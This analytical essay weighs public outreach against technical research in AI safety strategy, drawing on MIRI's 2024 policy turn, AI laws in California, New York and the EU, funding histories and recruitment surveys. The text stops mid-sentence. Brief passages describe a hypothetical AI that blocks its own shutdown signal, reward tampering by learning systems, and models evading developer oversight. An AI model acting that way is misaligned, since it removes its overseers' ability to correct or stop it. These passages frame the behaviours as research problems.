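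In May 2024, MIRI made policymakers the main audience of its communications strategy. It argued that they would pass and enforce strong enough laws "if and only if" they came to understand that misaligned smarter-than-human AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) would kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI reasoned that policymakers usually compromise, so if they thought of extinction as one concern among many, they would bargain over a bill until it no longer prevented anything.

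MIRI gave the general public a weaker role. Elected officials want to please their constituents, so regulation becomes more likely as more people call for it. MIRI thought discussion of its specific measures would help even if they were not universally popular. It also wanted to reach people who advise policymakers, particularly those with national security experience, because some policymakers lack the background to check its claims. It did not expect to convince the great majority of recognised AI experts, and it left protests and grass-roots campaigns to others.

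The phrase "if and only if" covers two claims, that officials who do not grasp the danger will never pass strong enough laws and that officials who do grasp it will. The second is harder to believe, because a convinced legislator can still lose the vote. MIRI offered both as reasons for its plan without testing either. It also wanted officials to understand the danger of superintelligent AI, which is not quite the same as understanding the intelligence explosion. A senator could believe that superintelligent AI would kill everyone while expecting people to build it slowly and without much help from AI.

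### What voters understood about fallout and ozone

The campaign against nuclear testing shows how much a public can achieve without understanding the whole problem. Atmospheric tests released strontium-90, a radioactive substance that passes into milk and then into children's bones and teeth. An essay in The New York Review of Books argues that this gave opponents of the arms race a more effective issue than the general danger of nuclear war, because the threat was now in babies' milk. Researchers in St. Louis measured strontium-90 in children's baby teeth. *Incisors in the heartland*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, recounts that the physician Eric Reiss presented results from the study to the US Senate in support of the 1963 test ban treaty.

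Public opinion affected the negotiations. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents, lists world opinion among the concerns that drove the US position, along with pressure from allies, Soviet weapons progress and the possible spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. Officials understood all these concerns, but a parent in St. Louis needed to know only that the tests were contaminating milk.

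Accounts differ on how much the American public wanted the treaty. The *New York Review* essay describes overwhelming majority support. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* reports that President Kennedy spent the two months after the signing persuading a fearful public and a divided Senate. Both could be right if most people wanted the fallout to stop but distrusted an agreement with the Soviet Union. In that case, the public supplied a general demand and Kennedy had to win support for a particular way of meeting it, which is close to the division of labour MIRI had in mind in 2024.

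The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. It allowed underground tests because banning them would have required inspections on Soviet territory, which the Kremlin did not want. Most people had been worried about fallout, and they no longer had to fear new American or Soviet fallout in their milk, but the two countries went on developing nuclear weapons. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) describes how Americans lost interest in nuclear weapons after 1963, and the *New York Review* essay calls the treaty a bonanza for the military and its industrial allies.

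This counts against the idea that voters must fully understand a danger before they can demand action on it. But it is also the best historical support for the public-first view, because a public worried about one visible harm may stop pressing for action once a law deals with that harm. If voters demand action on AI only because of lost jobs or chatbots that harm children, they may be satisfied with rules that do nothing about superintelligence.

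The 1987 Montreal Protocol had a happier result. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer. Few voters could have explained the chemistry, but many could understand that less ozone means more ultraviolet light and more skin cancer. American shoppers began to avoid aerosol sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned most uses of the gases in spray cans. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985. Two dozen countries signed the Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had agreed on what caused the hole.

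A simple fear was enough in the ozone case because it led people to oppose the gases that caused the damage. Nuclear fallout, by contrast, was only one danger of the arms race. The chemical companies also had less reason to resist, since they could develop substitutes, and DuPont, the largest producer, had supported international limits in 1986. An AI company has no obvious substitute for more capable AI. A government that wanted to stop such a company would probably need more determination than the negotiators at Montreal did.

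### How the first AI laws passed

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, more than eighteen months before ChatGPT appeared. Officials, legislators, companies and advocacy groups shaped most of it, and the European Parliament and the member states approved it in 2024. This is another case of officials starting work before voters had much chance to demand it.

In California, Senator Scott Wiener's first AI safety bill, SB 1047, would have made developers of the most expensive AI models take reasonable measures to prevent catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill focused on the largest models, whether or not they were used in high-risk settings, and was not based on empirical evidence. He then appointed a group of experts, whose report became the basis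 for Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes both bills.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, law since September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Developers must be able to shut the whole system down | No such duty |
| Before release | Developers may not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Developers publish a report on the model, and the largest also summarise their risk assessments |
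| Audits | An outside auditor checks compliance | None, after legislators removed audits due to start in 2030 |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing power for training, or 30% for repeat offences | $1 million |

The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. Labour groups, AI safety groups and Anthropic supported it, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, opposed it. An earlier version passed the state Senate 37 to 0. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators then narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, including by lowering the maximum penalty from $10 million.

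New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act had a similar history. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. Andrews reports in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* that the final text reduced developers' duties after pressure from the technology industry conflicted with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. Hochul signed the amended version in March 2026. The law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as close to California's law in many respects. The New York law takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and requires large developers to write and publish safety protocols.

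While the two legislatures were debating these bills, few Americans named AI when pollsters asked for the country's most important problem, whatever they said when asked about AI directly. The sponsors still got laws passed, so officials evidently do not need much demand from voters to impose transparency on rich developers. But the sponsors lost many of the provisions that would have constrained developers most, which fits the view that tougher rules need voter support. It does not prove that view, because Newsom might have vetoed SB 1047 with the same technical objections even if more voters had cared.

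### AI that automates AI research

None of these laws limits how much AI research a company may hand over to AI. California defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A company could have AI do nearly all its research without creating a risk that meets this definition, even if its models were improving faster than its staff could check them.

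The nearest provision covers what companies do with unreleased models. Under the text in AGORA, large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI, including the risk that a model evades human oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments, normally every three months. An intelligence explosion would probably start with internal use, so these summaries might give officials some warning. The public would not see them, because legislators exempted them from the state's public records law.

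The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". By default, these are models that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold. Regulators can also consider other measures, such as a model's test performance and number of users, and a scientific panel can warn them about models below the threshold. The Act's recitals, which are explanatory passages before its articles, mention models that copy themselves or train other models as a possible risk. This comes close to the idea of an intelligence explosion, but a recital does not create a duty by itself.

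California's legislators at least had the chance to read about the idea. The committee wrote in its analysis that a sufficiently advanced AI could create its own successor, and that some people call the result a "technological singularity". It added that some experts doubted such milestones were imminent or even attainable. The committee cited a 2009 *New York Times* article for the term, so an explanation written for the general public had reached a legislature sixteen years later.

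The legislators passed the bill that month without a rule on automated AI research. A public-first advocate could say that the legislators had no reason to fight the companies over a danger no voter had raised with them. A research-first advocate could answer that the legislators couldn't have written such a rule, because nobody had given them an agreed way to measure how much of its research a company had automated, or a safe level for a limit.

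## Have money and researchers come from explaining the idea to the public?

Nobody funds or works on research into a danger they have never heard of, so some people on the public-first side conclude that technical AI safety will lack money and staff until the public understands the danger. But a few rich donors and a few hundred researchers can sustain a small field, whatever everyone else believes. The claim therefore depends on whether past funding and researchers came from explaining the danger to the public or to a much smaller audience.

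### Jaan Tallinn

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, made his money as a founding engineer of Skype. He is usually said to have become a donor after reading Yudkowsky's essays online, but Fortune (2020) traces his first worries about superhuman AI to his early investment in the AI company DeepMind.

The dates slightly favour the essays. In an interview for the conference series Effective Altruism Global (2018), the moderator recalled meeting Tallinn eight years earlier, around the time Tallinn gave a talk about what to do after Skype at a Singularity Summit event. DeepMind started only in 2010, so if the moderator remembered the year correctly, Tallinn was already in touch with the Singularity Institute's circle at about the earliest time he could have invested in it. Both accounts may be partly true, since an investor who had read Yudkowsky would have had more reason to worry about what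 DeepMind was building.

Tallinn co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012, with an initial gift of about $200,000, and later the Future of Life Institute in Massachusetts. He also donated to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and he is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported MIRI for years.

Yudkowsky wrote for anyone who cared to read him, but the financial benefit came from one rich reader, Tallinn. This is a good argument for publishing the case openly, because the institute could not have known beforehand which reader would give money. It gives little support to the idea that the general public had to understand the case.

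### Bostrom's book and Musk's $10 million

*Superintelligence*, a dense book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, came out in the summer of 2014 and still became a bestseller. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter that August. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute invited a few dozen people, mostly AI researchers from universities and companies, to a conference in Puerto Rico that was closed to journalists. Musk attended, and within two weeks he had promised the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. Nearly 300 teams applied for grants, and that July the institute awarded 37 of them about $7 million in total, with money from Musk and Open Philanthropy.

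Fortune says that Musk's fears, like Tallinn's, began with DeepMind, which he had invested in before the book appeared. The book may have contributed to his $10 million donation by strengthening a worry he already had, while the conference showed him a group of serious researchers and gave him something to fund. The Future of Life Institute, which distributed the money as grants, existed partly because of Tallinn, so the two cases are not independent evidence.

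The book reached a broad audience, but the money came from one man after a private meeting. Someone who favors explaining the idea to the public first could reply that the bestseller made the subject respectable enough for scientists to accept the invitation. That is plausible, though Stuart Russell and others were also talking to AI researchers directly at the time.

The grant competition also attracted hundreds of researchers, who proposed safety projects within months of learning that funding was available, when very few voters had heard of the problem. Some were probably relabeling existing work, so the 300 applications don't mean that 300 teams had become worried about superintelligence.

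### The British government in 2023

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. The taskforce was initially meant to help Britain build and adopt AI as well as make it safe. In May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, and in June he chose Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had just published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". The taskforce then concentrated on testing advanced models for dangerous abilities, and in November, around the time of the international summit at Bletchley Park, it became the AI Safety Institute. Its senior recruits included Geoffrey Irving, who had already worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind.

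Only Sunak, his ministers and their advisers had to be persuaded. They could redirect money they had already announced, without a new law or an election. The company heads they consulted knew the argument about superintelligence well.

The public mattered more here than it had to Tallinn or Musk, though it is hard to say how much. The government acted in the same spring that Yudkowsky and Hinton gave their public warnings. Ministers read newspapers and, unlike private donors, have to defend their spending to other people. But the headlines could alarm people who didn't understand the idea of an intelligence explosion, and Sunak acted without finding out whether they did. Labour kept the institute after winning the 2024 election and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

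The funding in these cases did not depend on the public understanding the idea first, which refutes the strict version of the claim. A weaker version is still plausible, because Yudkowsky's essays, Bostrom's book and the warnings of 2023 were all public, and researchers who explained the idea only in private might have missed some of the people who later funded the field.

### How researchers say they got involved

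Researchers are harder to trace than donors, because there are more of them and most have no reason to tell their story in public. Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed about 200 people, most of them involved or interested in work to improve the long-term future, including work on AI. It asked which community-building efforts had drawn them in or helped them do more, and how and when they first encountered effective altruism and related ideas. The survey was a clear improvement on Muehlhauser's informal tally of 2013.

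The survey was invitation-only, however, and most invitations went to people whom Open Philanthropy or its advisers already knew. Open Philanthropy expected to have missed many people doing valuable work, including some whom its advisers had never met or had misjudged. This selection probably favours routes through the funder's own network, such as student groups and conferences. An engineer who changed jobs after seeing a documentary but never met anyone from effective altruism had little chance of being invited. Like Muehlhauser's tally, the survey left out people who heard the same explanation and did nothing.

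In 2014, LessWrong was the most common way people first heard of effective altruism. By 2024 its share was far smaller and the careers charity 80,000 Hours had overtaken it, so a 2020 finding about what brings people in may already be out of date.

Newer evidence comes from MATS, a fellowship that trains AI safety researchers by pairing them with experienced mentors. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 former fellows answered its alumni survey. When asked how the programme had helped them, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 named a stronger CV, 24 named professional connections and 21 named a reference from their mentor. Skills were the most common answer, but the other three, which all concern contacts or credentials, were named 75 times in total.

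These answers describe what happened to people after they decided to apply. A fellow who ticked "stronger CV" could have read *Superintelligence* at school, heard about AI safety from a friend or just wanted a research job. The survey was also voluntary, and MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply.

According to MATS (2026), about 2,200 people applied for its summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers, roughly one in eighteen. After interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, MATS concluded that organisations were short of senior researchers who could supervise beginners. This shortage made organisations extremely selective and kept promising candidates out. AI was making the problem worse by raising the standard that new human researchers had to meet.

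If that is right, a video that inspires a student to apply mostly adds to the number of people competing for the same places. Better outreach could still improve the quality of those accepted. MATS found that mentors' average ratings of fellows had hardly changed over four cohorts, and thought that quality depended more on who applied than on how it chose among them. That is a reason to seek stronger applicants, though it favours outreach to gifted programmers and mathematicians over outreach to the general public.

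### What a minute of attention costs

Video makers reach far more people than a fellowship or a conference, and in September 2025 two funders tried to work out what that attention costs. Austin Chen runs projects at Manifund, a website where donors pay for charitable work, and Marcus Abramovitch helps distribute money there. Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, compared channels by "quality-adjusted viewer-minutes" per dollar. The number of these minutes is

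views × video length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

Qa is the quality of the audience. A person chosen at random from the world counts as 1, and an audience consisting only of the US president might count as a billion. Qf measures how well the video conveys an important message, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. A video has a Qf of 0.5 if two minutes of it are worth one minute of a Miles video. Qm measures how close the message is to the one the evaluator most wants to send, from 1 for the same message to -1 for the opposite. An evaluator who mainly wants viewers to change career, and cares half as much about a pause in AI development, would give a video calling for a pause a Qm of 0.5.

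Abramovitch included the value of unpaid time in each channel's cost and subtracted its advertising revenue. When creators did not send him their data, he assumed that viewers watched 33% of each video.

He estimated that good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying people the average world income to watch would buy about 10 minutes per dollar, and advertising on YouTube or during the Super Bowl about 8. Adjusting for the Super Bowl's richer audience raised its figure to 24. The best results came from channels that earned money and from well-made videos of five to thirty minutes. Manifund had a stake in the result, since videos were among its most popular projects and Chen was considering a programme to train more people to make them. Mox, the workspace he had in mind for the programme, later advertised such a fellowship, citing about 120 viewer-minutes per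 dollar.

Abramovitch also posted the study on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, and several of the creators he had rated replied. Michaël Trazzi, who posts interview clips on TikTok, said the study got his viewing time wrong by a factor of ten. He calculated 389 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar for his clips, compared with 18 in the study. Abramovitch answered that he had asked for viewing minutes but received only view counts, and that Trazzi was leaving out weeks of unpaid work. Even with the higher cost that Abramovitch wanted to use, Trazzi's clips came to about 160 minutes per dollar before adjusting for quality.

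Other critics doubted that every minute watched should count equally. One would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch an hour, although the total time is similar. Abramovitch disagreed and asked when anyone had ever acted because of a video lasting a minute or less. The ranking depends heavily on which measure is used. When a commenter counted views instead of minutes, Trazzi's TikTok clips came first with 217 views per dollar, while Miles had 7.

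The audience weights are the weakest part of the study. Abramovitch gave Miles's viewers a weight of 12 and those of Rational Animations, a channel with more views, a weight of 4, largely because all of the roughly 50 people he asked about AI safety video makers named Miles first. He had found about 46 of them at Mox or a social event called Taco Tuesday. Trazzi pointed out that Miles was also the earliest AI safety YouTuber, so people who had been in the field for years would naturally think of him. The poll shows that Miles is well known among people close to the field, but not what his average viewer is like.

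Another objection is that viewer-minutes matter only if they lead to something. One commenter compared counting them to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. Trazzi gave the example of a video that the channel Siliconversations made solely to get viewers to email their representatives. It produced about 2,000 emails from 80,000 views, or 2.5%. He said a collaboration between Rational Animations and ControlAI reached a larger audience but led to fewer emails. Abramovitch accepted that minutes were only a proxy and said the study should not cause large shifts in funding.

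### From a viewer-minute to a researcher

The study does not estimate the cost of one more researcher, the figure that matters most for staffing. Miles's channel shows how such a calculation might work and how much guesswork it involves. Abramovitch estimated that the channel had cost $1 million and produced 31.6 million viewer-minutes. Miles replied that he had received only about $300,000 in grants and that viewers had watched 46.4 million minutes. His cost figure leaves out years of unpaid work, so the true cost per minute probably lies between the two estimates.

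| Step | Rate | Basis for the rate | Cost so far, Abramovitch's figures | Cost so far, Miles's figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody watches for one minute | | Cost divided by minutes | 3.2 cents | 0.65 cents |
| One person watches enough to take an interest | 60 minutes | Assumed | $1.90 | $0.39 |
| One such person applies for a fellowship | 1 in 1,000 | Assumed | $1,900 | $390 |
| One applicant gets a place | 120 in 2,200 | MATS in summer 2026, assumed to apply to these viewers | $34,800 | $7,100 |
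| One fellow becomes a safety researcher | 1 in 2 | Assumed | $69,600 | $14,200 |
| The researcher would not have joined the field otherwise | 1 in 2 | Assumed | $139,000 | $28,500 |

On these assumptions, the channel has produced seven to eleven researchers the field would not otherwise have had. That would be cheap, since even the higher estimate of the cost per researcher is roughly what a laboratory might pay one for a year or less. But nobody has measured the share of viewers who apply. If it is 1 in 10,000, each researcher costs $1.4 million on Abramovitch's figures and $285,000 on Miles's.

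Abramovitch did meet three people who told him they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. If they were the only ones, the cost per recruit was $333,000 on his figures or $100,000 on Miles's. There are almost certainly more, because he met these three while questioning about 50 people, mostly in one city. But the three may have credited the videos with a decision that had several causes.

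Another problem with the table is that it counts every viewer who gets a fellowship place as an addition to the field, but MATS had about 120 places to offer however many people applied. If a viewer of Miles's videos takes a place that would have gone to someone almost as good, the field gains only the difference between them. Until there are more mentors, the cost of an *extra* researcher could therefore be many times higher than the table suggests. The same videos would have been worth more when few people wanted to enter the field, but hardly anyone was paying for them then.

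### Broad and narrow audiences

MIRI and the Future of Life Institute have both had more success raising large sums from a narrow audience than from the public. Few organisations specialise in advising very rich donors. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) names only two that run funds and advise donors on AI safety independently of it, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and Longview Philanthropy. A research group can approach all three in a week. But a group that relies on a few large donors can lose most of its income if one or two of them change their minds, and it may feel pressure to study whatever they find convincing.

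A broad audience could in principle supply steadier money, and public-first advocates can point to climate change. Nearly everyone has heard of it, and Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropists spent roughly $9 billion to $15 billion on reducing it in 2023, far more than AI safety receives. Public awareness may have helped raise that money, but floods and heatwaves may have helped too, and AI safety advocates have no comparable record of damage from superintelligence to show donors.

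The better audience for recruiting researchers depends on the kind of researcher the field lacks. Videos and popular books can reach a teenager in a town with no AI safety group, whom recruiters would have missed, but she may need ten years before she can supervise others. Organisations that need supervisors now will find most of them among people who already run research groups.

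## Does outreach take resources from work that only specialists can do?

Outreach brings in some money and researchers, but it also takes money and researchers' time. People who hold the research-first view think it usually takes more than it brings in that matters to the research, because few people can do this work and parts of it must be done in a fixed order, so they can't be sped up later. They also argue that a well-posed technical problem can attract researchers who aren't worried about AI, and that a government can't require a safety method that nobody has invented.

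Several of these points came up in October 2013, when MIRI met Steinhardt, Amodei and Holden Karnofsky, then a head of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky had called the meeting because the three of them kept telling one another that MIRI's strategy was bad. They disagreed with MIRI more about who could do safety research than about whether it mattered.

### How few people can do the work

Yudkowsky told the guests that MIRI was gathering people to do research rather than to influence others. He had never had much hope of giving a random AGI project, thirty years later, results that would make its machine safe. He thought the builders would need to have cared about safety from the start. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, whose designers choose an architecture that lets them guarantee limits on its behaviour, even though another would take less effort. According to Open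 Philanthropy's transcript, he also said that hardly anyone had decided to think about the problem full-time.

The field has grown since, but the number of people doing original work may still be small. A commenter on MIRI's January 2024 strategy update guessed that only ten to twenty people had ever formed an original line of attack on alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. If that is right, moving one of them to outreach removes 5% to 10% of the field's original thinkers. The commenter still had hope for research, citing the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether because they all believed in absolute rest, until Einstein dropped the assumption and progress came suddenly. The commenter wanted more people working from different assumptions, and worried that the growing push towards policy would discourage them.

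Karnofsky thought the shortage was a reason to do more outreach to academics. He believed the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team Yudkowsky had trained, and needed a large, decentralised community like the one that works on string theory. He thought academics mainly lacked "cause neutrality", the willingness to choose a problem because it is important, and he expected many to do good work once someone had interested them. Yudkowsky thought they lacked other things too, because in his experience newcomers did not ask what could go wrong with their own ideas. Steinhardt replied that MIRI should not judge people by the proposals they make in their first hundred hours.

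Later events partly support Karnofsky. Nearly 300 teams applied for the Future of Life Institute's grants in 2015, so plenty of researchers were willing to do the work. But in late 2025 MATS still found a shortage of people experienced enough to supervise beginners. The research-first argument is therefore much stronger when applied to senior researchers' time than to that of researchers in general.

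Yudkowsky also distrusted a large open field because other people could use most of its work to build a machine with the wrong goal. He expected about 10% of the work to go into giving a machine the right goal and the other 90% into building the rest of it to an unusually rigorous standard. He said he would like Karnofsky's plan better if he could see how everyone might learn to build a friendly AI without someone learning to build an unfriendly one five years earlier.

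### A problem that needs no alarm

MIRI's favourite example of a well-posed problem was the Löbian obstacle, named after the logician Martin Löb. Suppose that an AI acts only when it has proved, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. To approve the successor, it has to establish that anything the successor proves safe really is safe. For each such claim P, it must therefore prove in T that if T proves P, then P is true. Löb's theorem states:

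If T proves "if T proves P, then P", then T proves P.

The AI can establish that a proof of P would be reliable only if P is already provable in T, so it cannot approve the successor's future proofs in general. It could approve a successor that uses a weaker formal system, but that successor would have to build an even weaker one, and the chain would eventually end.

A logician can work on this problem without believing that AI will ever be dangerous. Yudkowsky valued it for that reason, calling it "crisp and mathy", but did not think it was a big obstacle to building AI. He said it might have a simple solution, or might never arise in the theory people end up using. Paul Christiano was developing one promising approach, a version of logic that assigns probabilities to statements. Yudkowsky thought part of the difficulty arises only because ordinary logic demands infinite precision about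 what is true. Christiano's work had grown out of a MIRI workshop in November 2012, and he had just presented it at Harvard.

Posing problems like this takes specialists' time as well. Yudkowsky thought MIRI had to solve 50% to 80% of a problem before anyone else could take it on. Amodei thought a plain English description and a good reason to care would be enough. According to MIRI's summary of the meeting, he and Steinhardt expected academics to supply the mathematics themselves. If Amodei was right, one clear essay could recruit many researchers without taking much of specialists' time.

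In a conversation with Muehlhauser that MIRI (2014) published, Steinhardt said he would start the essay with the damage that badly engineered systems do, add that people rely more and more on autonomous systems, and conclude that someone needs to work out how to avoid unacceptable software errors. The essay would not have to mention an intelligence explosion. He thought cultural distance was a bigger problem than inferential distance when MIRI approached other researchers. Muehlhauser had already drafted a similar piece titled "Trustworthy autonomous programs", though he said the framing did not excite everyone.

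Both methods of recruitment can lead people to the wrong problem. A researcher who came for the logic may keep working on it after it stops being relevant, and one who came to prevent software errors may never consider a machine that resists correction. Steinhardt was much more interested in how an AI could learn what someone wants than in the Löbian obstacle.

### Research in a fixed order

Another problem Yudkowsky posed at the meeting shows why some research is hard to speed up. He wanted a design for an AI that can modify itself but has no incentive to remove its own shutdown button. Steinhardt proposed a machine that pursues its goal as well as it can, under a fixed rule that it shuts down whenever a certain light goes on. Yudkowsky objected that the machine could obey the rule and still put its hand in front of the button that turns on the light. A machine whose goal is to stack red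 blocks as high as possible will stack more of them if nobody turns it off. Steinhardt agreed. He thought that to solve the full problem, researchers first had to solve several others, such as how a machine should reason about a world that contains it.

When each step of research depends on the one before, adding researchers may not speed up the work much. Four steps that take three years each will take twelve years however many researchers the field has, and later funding cannot make up for a late start. Public attention can change much faster, as it did in the spring of 2023, so a research-first advocate might start the research now and leave the public campaign until later.

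Researchers can study some flaws without knowing the final design of advanced AI, because those flaws affect very broad classes of machine. Any system that learns from rewards, for example, might find it easier to tamper with the reward than to earn it. This partly answers the objection that early research may be useless because nobody knows what advanced AI will look like, just as a person trying to prevent computer hacking in 1945 would probably have guarded the punched cards. Waiting for better systems to experiment on could also mislead researchers, because a system too weak to tamper with its reward will look safe. Some of the underlying questions are also old. Philosophers have argued about Pascal's wager for more than 350 years without agreeing on how to treat tiny chances of enormous rewards, and a machine that maximises expected value would also need a way to treat them.

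The argument from fixed order depends heavily on how much time is left. *AI timelines and strategies* (Constantin, 2015) considers a basic research programme that takes ten to twenty years and points out that the right strategy depends on when powerful AI arrives. In MIRI's 2023 poll of its researchers, the median estimate was nine years, or about 2032. A programme that started from nothing in 2023 would finish between 2033 and 2043, so even the fastest version would be slightly late. If the research cannot go faster, the argument for starting it early becomes an argument for delaying AI.

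### Something for governments to require

In a footnote to the same 2024 update, Lisa Thiergart dissented from MIRI's turn to policy and communications. Her dissent was partly about what governments would do once persuaded. She accepted that pushing for effective regulation could help in the short term, but she thought regulators lacked a scientific way to regulate AI using measurements, and that solving the open questions about safety standards should be a priority for at least one or two years. She wanted MIRI to hire more staff for experimental research and to use its theoretical experience to support standards.

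She also wanted a different audience. MIRI planned to make philosophical arguments to the public, but she thought government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers at AI laboratories needed stronger technical evidence of the risk. She thought influencing the laboratories and building agreement among researchers was more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

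California and New York both passed laws within that period, faster than a pessimist might have expected. But legislators dropped or weakened many of the strictest provisions, and neither law limits automated AI research, for which there was no agreed measure. On the whole, this fits her view fairly well.

A government can act before a complete safety method exists. It could require a company to get a second opinion from an auditor, an insurer or a regulator before releasing a powerful model, or halt the largest training runs without knowing how to align a machine. But the auditor needs a test to apply, and inspectors enforcing a halt need a way to detect forbidden training. Thiergart's argument therefore gives good support to research on measurement and enforcement, but less to work on problems like the Löbian obstacle, because inspectors could do their job without it.

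### Whether outreach uses the same people

Muehlhauser recorded how long explanatory work took MIRI's staff in 2013. A short analysis for the institute's blog took 5 to 25 hours, an in-depth analysis took 10 to 60, and an interview with an expert took only a few. MIRI published 14 short analyses, nine in-depth ones and 16 interviews that year. The analyses alone took between 160 and 890 hours, or roughly one to five months of one person's work. Staff also spent more than 100 hours commenting on drafts of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*.

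That is a lot for a small institute, though many of these pieces were for researchers and needed a specialist to write them. Muehlhauser also concluded that explaining finished research was usually worth more per hour than new strategy research. MIRI and its collaborators at Oxford had worked out many strategic ideas that they had never clearly explained. He did not compare explanation with mathematical work on Friendly AI, so his conclusion does not show that a mathematician should stop that work to write essays.

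A public campaign mostly needs different skills from technical research. When MIRI announced its new priorities on the Effective Altruism Forum, a supporter asked whether staff hired for their technical knowledge could do outreach at all. Under a 2026 forum post about donations, a commenter in Britain with five or six years of lobbying experience and good contacts in government wrote that they wanted to move into AI safety but could not find jobs to apply for, having seen only one or two in the past six to twelve months. Hiring this person would cost money but would not take up researchers' time.

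MIRI had already tried to divide the work in 2013, when Yudkowsky said he wanted to leave community-building as far as possible to the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning. Outreach and research compete only for the time of people who can do both, and Yudkowsky is the obvious example. He and Soares spent time on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that they could have spent on alignment. But by January 2024 both believed that humanity should find ways to make people smarter before attempting technical alignment. By their own estimate, then, writing the book displaced little useful alignment research.

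### Research against advocacy

Some advocates go further and claim that the field devotes too few resources to persuasion. Jason Green-Lowe made this case in 2025 in seven posts, which *An Activist View of AI Governance* introduces. Using job titles on public websites and LinkedIn, he counted 202.5 full-time-equivalent AI governance researchers and 55.75 advocates in the United States, or about 3.6 researchers for each advocate. The ratio was still almost three to one after he allowed for researchers who do some advocacy.

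He thinks the ratio should be reversed, because governance research helps only when someone uses it to change a law. A surveyor is very useful to a thousand builders, but a firm with two workers should not employ one of them as a full-time surveyor. The comparison is less apt for research that many people can reuse, such as a good test for dangerous abilities, which could serve every legislature in the world. In his overview, he also complains of "orphaned" policies that nobody has worked out in detail and no politician supports, and working out the details of a policy is at least partly research.

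His count leaves out technical safety researchers, so it cannot show whether the field has too many of them. It also leaves out groups based in Britain and the ten staff of his own organisation, the Center for AI Policy, which was about to run out of money after most large safety funders had turned it down. He kept the list of names private but offered to show it to people with a good reason to see it.

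The forum post on which the British lobbyist commented, *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, gives newer figures on money. It compares 2025 grants to research and training groups with what the Center for AI Safety's political arm spent on lobbying.

| Organisation | Purpose | Amount in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | Training researchers | Nearly $40 million from Coefficient Giving |
| Redwood Research | Technical research | $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving |
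| FAR.AI | Technical research | More than $30 million from several funders |
| BlueDot Impact | Training | $25.6 million from Coefficient Giving |
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Lobbying | $310,000 spent |

Eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million on federal lobbying in the same year, though presumably not all of it on AI. The gap is large, but the figures are not equivalent, because a grant can pay for several years of work, while the lobbying figure covers one activity in one year. The post counts only three policy grants among 158 that Coefficient Giving listed for 2025, but that count came from a search for the word "policy", and a commenter named five more, all above $1 million. The post also notes that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that lobbies for safety laws.

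None of these figures shows how much goes to explaining AI to the general public rather than to lobbying. MIRI alone planned to spend $3.2 million on outreach in 2026, about ten times what the Action Fund spent on lobbying in 2025. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a field that long excluded the public by design and kept its discussions among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach. Public outreach therefore seems neglected too, though it may still be a poor use of money.

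American tax law makes some advocacy more expensive for donors. They can deduct gifts to ordinary charities, which may do only limited lobbying, but not gifts to groups that may lobby without limit. The post gives the example of a donor with an income of $5 million, for whom a $1 million gift to a research charity costs $658,750 after federal tax relief. At the same cost to the donor, a lobbying group would receive only $658,750, so it would have to do about 52% more good with each dollar to be the better choice.

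### The value of time and the value of research

A simple model shows what the two sides are disagreeing about. Let *g* be the chance that governance buys extra time, for example through a treaty that slows AI development. Let *s* be the chance that technical safety succeeds without extra time and *l* the chance that it succeeds with it. The overall chance of success is then

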